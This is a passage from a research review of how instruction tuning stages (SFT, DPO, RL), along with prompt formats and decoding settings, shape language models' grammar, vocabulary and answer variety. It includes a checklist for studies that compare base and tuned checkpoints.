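Grammatical habits are easier to measure than rare words, because every text contains hundreds of chances to use them. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compares 66 grammatical and rhetorical features in human and model text. The researchers gave each model about 500 words of a human text, had it write 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the real continuation. Their main analysis covers 8,290 texts, including news, fiction, academic writing, blogs, speech and scripts. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

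Reinhart and colleagues found that the tuned models used present participial clauses, as in "The storm passed, leaving the streets empty", at two to five times the human rate. The tuned models also used nominalizations, nouns such as "development" made from verbs or adjectives, at one and a half to two times the human rate. The Llama base models were much closer to human rates on both features. The evidence that the tuned models differ from people is solid, because the study compared paired texts instead of pooled words and applied a Bonferroni correction. However, it tested each model against human text and did not directly test the base model against the instruct model.

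Only the Llama results can show the effects of tuning, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model. Comparing tuned models with people is not enough to identify those effects. For example, all four Llama models, base and instruct, joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people do, so this difference existed before tuning.

Text from the base models was also harder to tell from human text. A simple statistical classifier separated the two with about 75% accuracy for a Llama base model, compared with well over 90% for the tuned models. Juzek and colleagues found that instruct models were usually closer to human usage than base models, but Llama was the one family in which they found the opposite, so the two studies agree on the family they share. It is still unknown whether tuning makes grammar less human in the other five families.

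Reinhart and colleagues also counted words, and their list differs from the one for scientific abstracts. The words that the Llama instruct models overused most, compared with people, include "unease", "palpable" and "camaraderie", which would suit a novel. "Intricate" is on the list for the larger model, but "nuanced" and "underscore" are not in the top ten for either model. The words a tuned model overuses therefore depend on what the researcher asked it to write.

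Clustered words also affect the base models' lists. The smaller base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times. If the researchers had ranked words by how much their rate fell from the base model to the instruct model, "Deborah" might have looked like a word that tuning suppressed.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* combines similar features into six broader dimensions, such as how narrative a text is or how involved its author seems. Of all the models tested in English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style. The study also compared GPT-3.5 in chat mode with a version that continues text. On the first two dimensions, they differed mainly in fiction and little in news and academic texts. The text-continuation version had already gone through RLHF, so this is not a true before-and-after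 comparison. Still, the result suggests that studies of scientific abstracts could miss much of what tuning does to style.

### Repeating the user's sentence structures

A grammatical change can also be a side effect of a simpler change. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* tests whether tuned models copy the sentence structures of the person they are talking to, using eight base–instruct pairs from the Llama and Gemma families. Each model wrote replacements for one speaker's lines in short everyday conversations, and a program broke every line into grammatical rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase".

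In all eight pairs, the instruct model reused more of the rules from the previous line than the base model did. For the smallest Llama model, the share of rules reused rose from 16.3% to 25.7%. If tuning had no effect, all eight pairs would change in the same direction less than 1% of the time.

But the instruct models' replies also contained more grammatical structure, and a reply that uses more grammatical rules will share more rules with any text. Their replies even overlapped more with unrelated lines from other conversations. Among replies with the same number of distinct rules, the result reversed, and the instruct models' odds of reusing a given rule were about 40% lower than the base models'.

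Both results are correct. Users do see more of their own sentence structures in the replies, but this is because the replies contain more structure, not because the model copies more readily. A weakness of the second comparison is that it holds constant the amount of structure in a reply, which tuning itself changes. The 40% figure therefore leaves out part of tuning's effect and applies only to replies with similar amounts of structure.

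### Em dashes

There is hardly any evidence on whether tuning causes the frequent em dashes that many people treat as a sign of AI writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) compared essays on ten everyday topics from the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the instruct model used none in 9,241.

Tuning probably made em dashes rarer in this model, though most complaints about chatbots would suggest the opposite. If both models used em dashes at the same rate, and each dash were independent, all four would appear in the base model's text about 5% of the time. The dashes might not be independent, however, because they might come from a single essay. Freeburg's main experiment adds some support, because the same instruct model wrote about 10,000 more words without formatting restrictions and again used no em dashes. Including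 that text lowers the 5% to just under 1%, though Freeburg ran the model differently there.

Freeburg attributes the drop to RLHF and argues that the same kind of training made em dashes more common in other companies' models. Without formatting restrictions, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per thousand words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and GPT-5.4 used 1.4. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2, ranging from 0.3 to 17.1. But outsiders cannot check whether tuning raised or lowered the rates of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, because their base versions are not public. Even for Llama, SFT rather than RLHF could have removed the em dashes.

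## How much of the difference comes from prompts and decoding?

A word can become more common from one checkpoint to the next because researchers used different prompts, sampling methods or text processing for the two models. Some of these effects are small, but others are as large as those that studies attribute to training.

### Chat templates

An instruct model normally receives its prompt inside a chat template, a wrapper of special tokens that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model normally receives plain text, so the usual comparison between the two changes the prompt as well as the weights.

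Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the chat template and compared how varied the answers were. The answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing the template doubled the average difference in meaning between answers on one story task, from 0.19 to 0.38. The SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, one of the five models, showed the same effect on eight of nine tasks, so a template can narrow a model's answers without any preference tuning.

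The special tokens were only partly responsible for the reduced variety. When Yun and colleagues replaced them with meaningless ones, or with the plain labels "user" and "assistant", the answers were still clearly less varied than with a bare instruction.

Some of the extra variety may be mistakes, because a tuned model works less well outside the format it was trained on. Yun and colleagues tuned a small Llama model with a template, and its accuracy on maths word problems fell from 39% to 24% when they left the template out. A second version, tuned without a template, reached 44%. On one set of story prompts, the second version's answers were nearly as varied as the first model's were without the template (0.53 against 0.55, compared with 0.42 with the template). But on the two other story tasks, the second version recovered less than a third of the lost variety, so much of the apparent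 effect of removing the template on those tasks probably came from using a format the model hadn't been trained on.

### Crossing checkpoints with prompt formats

The best control is to run each checkpoint in each format. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) does this with four combinations: the base model in plain text, the base model in its tuned partner's chat template, the tuned model in plain text, and the tuned model in the template. Suppose a word occurs at these rates per million words:

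| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 12 |
| Instruct | 40 | 100 |

The usual comparison, base in plain text against instruct in the template, shows a rise of 90. With plain text for both models the rise is only 30, and the other 60 appears when the instruct model gets its template. The interaction is the template's effect on the instruct model minus its effect on the base model:

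(100 − 40) − (12 − 10) = 58

These 58 occurrences are a real effect of training, but they depend on the format. The template hardly affects the base model, so tuning must have taught the instruct model to use the word when the template is present. If the base model had used the word 70 times per million in the template, most of the rise would have come from the format.

The interaction also depends on the scale. If the template doubled both rates, from 10 to 20 and from 40 to 80, the interaction would be 30 (40 minus 10) on the original scale but zero on a log scale. A study that reports fold changes should also calculate the interaction on a log scale.

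*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) ran every checkpoint both in plain text and in the template. It measured in logits how firmly each model favoured an answer, where each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The template changed this by less than half a logit for most base models. The instruct versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 were about as firm in plain text as in the template, so their extra firmness over the base models did not depend on the format. Mistral's instruct models favoured an answer by 5 to 8 logits in plain text but by 14 to 16 in the template. Testing Mistral only in its template would therefore show a much larger effect of tuning than testing it only in plain text.

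*As a Language Model* (2026) uses the same design to study how models refer to themselves. The template switched how they did so, and the researchers could reproduce the switch by directly changing a model's internal activity. This fits the idea that tuning teaches a model to treat the template as a cue.

### When the base model cannot use the template

Sometimes one of the four combinations is useless. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gave plain text to the base version of Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters because it produced gibberish in the chat template. On questions about the model's own experience, the word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the instruct model's answers and fewer than 9% of the base model's. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of tuning with those of the template.

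One solution is to remove the template from the instruct model instead. *LLM DNA* (2025), which uses models' outputs to identify related models, became 1–3% more accurate with this change. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 base and instruct models the same plain prompts, then repeated the test with the template. The instruct model scored higher at every model size in both tests. Two of the instruct models had much larger margins with the template, so the direction of the result was safer to report than its size.

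Another solution is few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the question to show a base model what kind of answer to give. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this with the base version of Gemma 2 9B. Three examples raised its accuracy by 20 to 54 percentage points, but at most 22% of its answers had the numbered reasoning steps that the instruct version wrote reliably. Few-shot prompting can therefore close much of the gap in ability, but most of the difference in format can remain.

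Few-shot prompting can distort word counts because a base model tends to copy the style of its examples. If a chatbot wrote the examples, the base model may pick up the chatbot's vocabulary. Researchers should use human-written examples, give the base and tuned models the same ones, and repeat the test with a different set.

Plain continuation works best for tasks that base models do naturally, such as finishing an abstract. It works badly for questions, since a base model may respond with more questions. No single format is neutral, so it helps to check whether a finding holds in at least two formats.

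The prompt's wording also affects the answers. In his one-word census, Parikh found that "diamond" made up 30% of models' answers when he asked for a gemstone and 88% when he asked for a precious stone. Researchers who test only one wording cannot tell whether their result would hold with another. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* tested 14 additional formulations for this reason.

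### Temperature and greedy decoding

Even with identical prompts, the decoding settings can enlarge or hide a change in the model's probabilities. Suppose a model has to choose between "delve" and "explore", and tuning raises the probability of "delve" from 0.48 to 0.52. At temperature T, a word with probability p in a two-word choice appears with probability

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

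Greedy decoding always picks the more likely word. The same small change therefore looks very different under different settings:

| Decoding | Before tuning | After tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 48% | 52% | 4 points |
| Temperature 0.5 | 46% | 54% | 8 points |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

In a real corpus the effect is less extreme, because the word's probability varies from sentence to sentence. If it were spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.60 before tuning, greedy decoding would choose "delve" in half of the sentences. Adding 0.04 everywhere would raise that share to 70%, and this 20-point increase is still five times the true change.

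Greedy decoding can also hide a large change. If the probability of "delve" rose from 0.05 to 0.45 but another word was still more likely, "delve" would appear 0% of the time before and after tuning.

Top-p sampling has a similar threshold. It keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a limit, say 0.9. If a word has a probability of 0.08 and the only alternative has 0.92, the word never appears. If the word rises to 0.12, the alternative falls to 0.88, which is below the limit, so the word is kept and appears 12% of the time.

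Researchers also have to decide whether to give both checkpoints the same decoding settings or the ones the developer recommends for each. Recommended settings show what users are likely to see. Using the same settings is better for finding out what training did. Temperature 1 without top-p is ideal because the samples then follow the model's own probabilities.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their OLMo 3 checkpoints at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0 with a stricter top-p. To see whether this mattered, they sampled the base model with both settings. The lower temperature reduced the variety of meaning in its answers by 11% on average and the variety of wording by 18%. Both reductions are much smaller than the 62% loss of variety in meaning that they found after SFT in the Think line, so temperature cannot explain that loss. However, the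 reduction was about a third on one programming task, and they ran this check only on the base model. Temperature could matter more for the later stages, where the changes were often much smaller than 62%.

### Served models

Outsiders often cannot control the settings of models they reach over the internet. When Parikh repeated the census at temperature 0, the setting took effect for only 58 of the 105 models as served. The other 47, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards, gave answers as varied as before.

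Among models that did comply, some of the most unusual became ordinary. Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are given the other models' answers, and each additional bit means the answers are half as likely on average. WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, moving it from fifth most unusual to least unusual. Phi-4 fell from 5.30 to 3.32 but remained the most unusual.

The measured effect of training can depend on the sampling temperature. Of two DeepSeek models that share a pretrained base, V3.2 scored 1.62 bits higher than V3-0324 at temperature 1, but only 0.55 bits higher at temperature 0. The later training had a much larger effect on how often V3.2 gave its less likely answers than on its first choices, so a study that used only one temperature would have missed part of the change.

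For models that ignore the temperature setting, Parikh also scored only each model's most frequent answer in each category. This doesn't require greedy decoding, but with eight answers per category, the most frequent one is sometimes uncertain.

Written reasoning is another default that can affect a comparison. Parikh could turn it off in 25 of the models in the census. These models averaged 1.54 bits by default and 2.10 with reasoning off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers by default. Base models have no such mode, so comparing one with a served assistant would include this effect. Turning off reasoning in OLMo 3 did not make its final answers more varied, so the effect does not occur on every measure.

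The host can also affect the score. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 3.57 bits when Parikh ran it on his own hardware with its weights quantised (compressed) to 8-bit precision, and 1.90 bits through an online service. This gap is about as large as the one between the two DeepSeek models at temperature 1. Quantisation may not be the main reason, because the service may also have used different reasoning or sampling defaults. Parikh therefore compares locally run checkpoints only with others from the same pipeline. An earlier version of the census repeated some categories with both DeepSeek models on the same host, and the difference between them remained.

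Official templates can differ even within one model family. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) found that the templates for two larger models added an empty reasoning section, while those for two smaller models did not. The researchers gave each base model the same template as its trained counterpart and checked every prompt by converting it to tokens and back.

### Repetition bans and minimum lengths

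Base models are prone to repeating themselves, especially with greedy decoding. Juzek and colleagues prevented this by forbidding any sequence of four tokens from occurring twice in the same text. The same rule changes the output more often for models that repeat themselves more. When it blocks a phrase, the model has to use a less likely word, which is then included in the word counts. The rule also blocks legitimate repetition, such as a second mention of a disease whose name is four tokens long.

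They also made every continuation at least 120 tokens long by blocking the token that ends a text. A model that would have stopped after 80 tokens had to keep generating text. "Furthermore" and "additionally", two of the content words with the largest shifts in the study, are natural ways to start an extra sentence. The minimum length may or may not have contributed to their rise. Repeating the analysis on only the continuations that would have passed 120 tokens anyway would test this.

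### Length and topic

Answer length can distort measures of variety as well as word counts. In a pilot for the census, Parikh let models answer freely and measured differences in meaning with a standard text-comparison model. Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model, seemed to be the clearest outlier because of its wordiness and formatting. When limited to one word, it gave quite conventional answers.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain their results, because tasks with similar answer lengths differ greatly in variety. Answers to maths word problems averaged 137 words and answers to questions about common misconceptions averaged 142, but the latter were twice as varied. But these figures are averages over all 13 checkpoints, so they show only that length doesn't explain the differences between tasks. The study is about differences between checkpoints, and testing whether length explains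 those would require comparing the checkpoints' answer lengths within each task.

Rates per million words don't fully solve the problem either, because different parts of a text use different words. Suppose both models use "underscore" in 4% of their concluding sentences and nowhere else. If 90% of the instruct model's continuations reach a conclusion and only 45% of the base model's do, the word will appear in twice as many continuations from the instruct model as from the base model. Comparing extracts from the same position helps, but only if both texts have the same structure.

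Topic drift has a similar effect. A base model may finish the abstract and start a new article, while the instruct model keeps to the original subject, as it did with radar. Researchers can exclude words that occur in the prompt. They can also compare the two models' log-probabilities on the same text, so that neither model can drift to another topic.

### Failed answers and cleaning

Removing failed answers can create a false difference between models. Suppose a base model and an instruct model each answer equal numbers of medical and chemistry prompts, and both use "crucial" in 10% of medical answers and 2% of chemistry answers. The overall rate is 6% for both. If the base model fails on 40% of the medical prompts and the researchers delete those failures, its overall rate drops to 5%, and the instruct model seems to use the word 20% more often.

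Dropping the same prompts for both models removes this false difference, although medical prompts then count for less. This works well if failures are rare, but if one checkpoint fails often, as base models do with harmful requests, the remaining prompts may differ greatly from the original set.

Researchers often use another language model to remove chat remarks and repetition, but that model tends to use certain words too. Juzek and Ward prompted GPT-4o to remove commentary and output the cleaned abstract, but did not prohibit rewriting. If GPT-4o rephrased some sentences, it could have added words it tends to use, making the difference between the two models look larger or smaller depending on which model's text it changed more.

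Juzek and colleagues improved on this by telling GPT-4.1-mini to delete text without paraphrasing, and by applying the same procedure to the human abstracts. The model may still have paraphrased, but a simple program can check this by confirming that every word in the cleaned text appears in the original, in the same order. Even correct deletions can affect the models unequally, because instruct models add more chat remarks and base models repeat themselves more.

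### What the PubMed studies controlled

The two studies of biomedical abstracts handled these problems differently:

| | Juzek and Ward | Juzek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Same instruction for both models | Plain text for base, extra instructions for instruct |
| Decoding | No settings given | Greedy for all, with a repetition ban |
| Length | Cut-off at twice the prompt's length | 120 to 200 tokens, then 50-lemma windows |
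| Topic drift | Noted for "radar" but not corrected | Each lemma counts once per window |
| Failed outputs | Removal of one model's text at a time | Removal of the human, base and instruct texts together |
| Cleaning | GPT-4o, with no ban on rewriting | GPT-4.1-mini, deletions only |
| Hosting | Both models run locally | Models run locally, with exact versions listed |

The later study is better in most respects. It also seems to have excluded little, since it kept about 2 million of a possible 2.1 million lemmas per model. Its main weakness is the prompt. Only the instruct models had a system message telling them not to repeat the user's text, which could have made them avoid words from the first half of the abstract.

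Neither study tried each model in both formats. Juzek and colleagues repeated their analysis with different window sizes and random seeds, and the scores hardly changed. But greedy decoding involves no randomness, so the seeds changed only the position of the windows. These checks support the study's method of counting words, but not its choice of prompts or decoding.

In the earlier study, both models received the same instruction, so the prompt's wording is unlikely to explain a 29-fold rise in "underscore". Greedy or low-temperature decoding, if the study used it, could have exaggerated the rise, however. The later study's shifts of 5 to 10 percentage points are more uncertain, because the different prompts could account for some of them.

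### A minimum set of checks

A reader can ask these questions of any study that compares checkpoints:

1. **Did both models receive the same text?** If not, look for a test of each model in each format. Without one, the result applies only to the formats in the study.
2. **Does the result hold with another wording?** Two or three versions of the prompt are much better than one.
3. **What were the decoding settings?** They should be the same for both models. If the study used greedy decoding or a low temperature, look for a repeat at temperature 1 or a comparison of probabilities.
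4. **Are the extracts comparable?** They should have the same length, come from the same part of the answer and stay on the same topic.
5. **How many answers did the researchers discard from each model?** They should report both numbers and drop the same prompts for both.
6. **Could the cleaning have added words?** The researchers should verify that it only deleted text, and show that the main result also appears in the raw output.
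7. **Did both models run under the same conditions?** This means the same precision, software and reasoning setting, with exact model versions.

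## Which training stage changes the outputs most?

In most pipelines with public checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning changes the outputs most. It accounts for most of the variety lost during tuning and most of the shift towards the answers that nearly all chatbots give. Some studies find a larger effect from preference tuning. The ranking depends on what the researchers measured, what data the developer used, and what the earlier stages had already changed.

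### Dividing a change between stages

The differences between neighbouring checkpoints always add up to the total change, but they don't measure each stage's share of the responsibility. A stage can only change what the earlier stages left, so the size of its effect can depend on the order of the stages. Suppose SFT and DPO would each halve the variety of any model's answers, and the base model starts at 100. If SFT comes first, it removes 50 points and DPO removes 25. Reversing the order would swap the two figures.

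Reporting each loss as a share of what was left before that stage solves the problem in this example, because both stages then remove 50%. It doesn't help when two stages teach the same thing. If the SFT examples and the preference pairs would each be enough to make a model open every answer by restating the question, the whole change appears after the earlier stage and the later one seems to do nothing.

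A stage's figure therefore measures how much the outputs changed when the developer added that stage at that point, not how much of the change would have disappeared if the developer had skipped it.

### Variety in OLMo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested their 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints on prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, programming, stories and contested questions. Each checkpoint wrote 16 answers to every prompt. The researchers used a separate model to convert each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how varied the answers were by the average distance between the vectors. The table gives the change at each stage in points, with the base model's variety set to 100. RL-Zero refers to the six models that Ai2 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

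| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

In the Think line, SFT accounts for the entire net loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the SFT data, which came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct line's came from a wider range of sources. This is plausible, since examples from only two models contain few ways of answering.

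The Instruct line's −38 is misleading because it compares the SFT checkpoint with the base model. Ai2 trained that checkpoint from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62 points. Variety went from 100 in the base model to 38 after the first round of SFT, 62 after the second, 39 after DPO and 34 after RL, so the second round of SFT added 24 points. SFT made the largest change in both lines, but its direction depended on the data and the starting checkpoint.

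DPO removed 23 points of variety in the Instruct line but only 4 in the Think line. This is partly because the Think line had less variety left to lose (38 points, compared with 62 in the Instruct line). But DPO also removed a larger share of what was left in the Instruct line, about 37% compared with 11% in the Think line. The two lines used different preference data, which may explain the rest of the gap.

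Reinforcement learning had a small effect on average from all three starting points, but the Instruct line's RL stage removed 37 points on grade-school maths problems. The reward for those problems depends only on the final answer, and the model increasingly used one method to reach it.

Only the Think models write out their reasoning, so the format could also have affected the comparison. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer directly. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on six tasks with checkable answers, but variety hardly changed. The largest recovery they mention was on stories, where the variety score regained 0.046 of the about 0.34 lost since the base model. Writing out the reasoning therefore doesn't make the answers alike, but training on other models' reasoning may still have done so.

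Counting distinct word sequences would have given a very different result. On the story prompts, the Think line's variety of meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final one, while a standard measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The tuned model told similar stories in more varied words. Base models tend to repeat themselves, which probably explains some of the rise.

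Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained when counting only correct answers, compared with 38% on one set of programming problems.

### One-word answers

Parikh ran the one-word census on open checkpoints as well as on finished chatbots. Each checkpoint answered each of the 96 prompts 20 times. The table gives the checkpoints' scores in bits, measured against the 105 chatbots. Lower scores again mean more conventional answers.

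| Pipeline | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

SFT accounts for 92% of the total fall in the largest model and 81% in the 7-billion-parameter one. In Tülu 3, the later stages moved the answers slightly away from the consensus.

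These percentages exaggerate the effect of SFT, because the base models had to continue raw text while the tuned models received a question in their chat format. Part of the fall comes from the model learning to give an answer. Parikh therefore also compared probabilities, which doesn't require the model to answer. For each category, Parikh took the chatbots' six or so most common answers and checked which one each checkpoint gave the highest probability. The base models already ranked the chatbots' most common answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In OLMo 3.1, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but that answer's share of the probability among the candidates rose from 44% to 58%.

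So SFT mostly strengthened preferences that the base model already had. However, the test compares only words that chatbots often choose, so a base model could rank "oak" above the other common trees and still give most of its probability to words outside the list.

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss large changes in between. When told to "Pick a word", the 105 chatbots answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The OLMo 3.1 base model never did so in 199 answers. After SFT, it was the model's most common answer, at 14%, but it fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL. A comparison of only the base and final models would have found about four extra uses in 200 answers, which could be chance. Preference tuning doesn't explain this model's use of the word, because DPO made it rarer.

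Parikh also found "serendipity" in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of these examples teach the model to use software tools, including an imaginary one that returns random words. That tool returned "serendipity" 21 times, more often than any other word. These tool examples could have caused the habit, but Parikh did not test this by retraining the model without them.

### Studies that point to preference tuning

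In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) concludes that DPO is the main reason tuned models repeat themselves. Liu asked each checkpoint 200 questions about common misconceptions, ten times each, and grouped answers whose spelling overlapped enough. If all ten answers to a question fell into one group, the model had given essentially the same answer every time. The main test used Zephyr, the tuned version of Mistral. A second test used Tülu 3, whose last checkpoint had been through both DPO and RLVR.

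| | Base | SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr: questions with one group | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Zephyr: average groups per question | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3: questions with one group | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tülu 3: average groups per question | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

The evidence for DPO comes largely from the first row, where the number of questions rises from 3 to 8. Even if the eight included all three, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.06. The second row, which uses all the data, shows nearly equal losses at SFT and DPO. In Tülu 3, the number of groups rose again after SFT.

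Counting only the questions whose answers all fall into one group also favours the later stage. If SFT reduces the answers to a question from ten groups to two, and DPO reduces them from two to one, the count rises only at DPO. Liu's separate measurement of entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, is better evidence. Entropy fell by 0.12 nats at SFT and by 0.28 at DPO.

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) also found that DPO reduced variety most, this time in stories written by the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo and OLMo 2. They generated 50 stories for each of 53 story ideas from a Reddit writing forum. To keep the base models on task, they started every story with the first 20 tokens of a different human-written story.

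Supplying 50 different openings was a sensible way to get stories out of a base model, but it may have hidden part of the effect of SFT. If SFT teaches a model to begin every story in much the same way, that habit can't show when the opening is already written. Every checkpoint was given the same openings, so they don't invalidate the finding about DPO, but they limit it to how models continue stories rather than how they start them.

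### Why the studies disagree

Studies of the same checkpoints disagree about which stage changes the outputs most, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measure. For OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, Peeperkorn and colleagues found that stories lost the most variety at DPO. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, asked the same model for random numbers and found the sharpest change at SFT. A random number is a single choice, while a story involves hundreds, so there is no reason to expect the same stage to change both the most.

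*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3 at each stage and found that their answers kept growing more alike during preference tuning, in overall meaning, individual sentences and vocabulary. Ai2 developed both pipelines, so similar preference data may have contributed. This kind of similarity can increase without either model becoming more repetitive.

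In some cases two stages change different things. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied factual errors that models make with near certainty. In a Llama 3.1 series, SFT made the model less uncertain when choosing a token, and preference tuning then widened the chosen token's lead over the alternatives. Both changes made confident errors more common, so neither stage alone explains the increase.

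The data may also matter. Liu found that variety fell further after SFT only in Zephyr, whose developers used about 60,000 preference pairs from a single dataset. Tülu 3's preference data came from several domains, and its training added RLVR after DPO. The SFT checkpoints and DPO settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

There is less evidence that model size changes which stage leads. SFT leads in both Parikh's 7-billion-parameter model and the 32-billion-parameter one, though it accounts for a larger share of the change in the larger model. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found the same pattern after SFT at 7 and 32 billion parameters in OLMo 3 and at 8 and 70 billion in Tülu 3. Size may matter more for the models that outsiders cannot study in stages. The most uniform answers in Liu's study came from the 14-billion-parameter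 Qwen 3, whose developers have not released an SFT checkpoint. For 28.5% of the questions, all of its answers fell into a single group.

### Does SFT introduce habits or reveal them?

A habit that appears at SFT may come from the SFT data, or SFT may have brought out a tendency the base model already had. Fortier and colleagues argue for the second explanation, saying that SFT can reveal and amplify uniformity but cannot introduce it.

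Researchers collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from every tuned checkpoint. After SFT, the answers to most questions were already very similar, and DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more so. The questions with the most uniform answers after SFT also tended to have the most uniform answers at the later stages, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. Most of the uniformity was therefore present before preference tuning, but its source is unclear because the comparison left out the base models, which need different prompts.

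To find out, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters themselves, using 950 general examples and 30 that showed how to answer a request for a metaphor. None of the 30 used the five topics in the test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images the model might choose for them. The tuned model still developed a favourite image for four of the five topics. The examples taught it a format, but the favourites must have come from somewhere else, most likely pretraining.

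The next experiment added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the image that was already the model's most common, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the metaphors the model then wrote. When it used the sixth most common image, the figure was 1% to 12%. When it used an absurd image, such as "time is a sandwich", the model didn't use it and still compared time to a river.

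But the absurd image did take hold when the researchers repeated the example five to seven times, which is less than 1% of the training data. So the claim that SFT cannot introduce a habit is too strong. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one example is a generous test, because models converge on many answers that never occur in their tuning data. Most habits probably do arise that way, but some could still come from repeated examples, and real SFT datasets contain millions of examples that other chatbots wrote, with many repeated phrases.

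In their last experiment, the researchers found that a few words in the style of an assistant were enough to make an untuned base model answer as uniformly as a tuned one. With the prompt "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the base models gave varied answers. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, Llama compared time to a river 87% of the time, and OLMo 3 compared it to a thief 85% of the time.

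This is strong evidence that the tendency exists before tuning, but not that it comes from human writing. Base models have often been trained on instruction data or chatbot text, and "Sure! Happy to help." may lead them to imitate it. Fortier and colleagues suspect this of Qwen 3, which needed less prompting than the others. The favourites also changed with the prompt, and the base model's favourite wasn't always the tuned model's. A base model seems to have several possible favourites for each topic, and the tuning data may help determine which one the tuned model favours.

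Samanta and colleagues describe the process in similar terms, comparing it to crystals forming in a liquid. They gave OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 checkpoints 15 tasks, such as naming a random digit or rolling a die. For each task they began the answer in 100 ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 answers for each beginning. The numbers the base models gave most often depended heavily on the beginning, but after SFT the beginning hardly mattered.

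They then looked for the source of the new pattern. For each task, they searched the base model's 100 distributions for the one closest to the SFT model's answers, which they called the seed, and identified the numbers that made up 90% of its probability. In OLMo 2, these numbers were 1.43 times as likely by the end of training as they had been on average in the base model. In Tülu 3, they were 1.28 times as likely. Preference tuning concentrated the answers on numbers that were already common, as expected from the ideal formula for RLHF and DPO. The exception was picking a number from 1 to 500, where probability didn't concentrate on the seed's most likely numbers.

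The evidence that SFT selected an existing distribution is weaker, because the researchers chose the seed for its resemblance to the result. With 100 distributions over ten digits, one of them may be close to almost any pattern. Researchers could test this by shuffling the SFT model's probabilities among the digits and seeing how well the best of the 100 matches the shuffled version. If it matched nearly as well, the original match would be little evidence of selection. The finding that SFT made the beginnings irrelevant avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on choosing a seed.

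Part of the dispute is over what counts as introducing a behaviour. A base model gives every possible answer some probability, so in a strict sense no training stage introduces anything. It is more useful to ask how likely the answer was before the stage. For "serendipity", 0 of 199 answers from the earlier checkpoint is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. A rise to 14% would look like amplification if it started from 1%, but like something new if it started from one in a million. Comparing the word's log-probability in the two checkpoints would settle this without further sampling.

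How to remove a habit depends on where it came from. If SFT data introduced it, deleting the relevant examples should work. But if the base model already tended towards it, the habit may return after training on any data that teaches the model to answer questions. In both cases, the habit began before preference tuning, though preference tuning could still make it stronger or weaker.

### A construction that open models mostly lack

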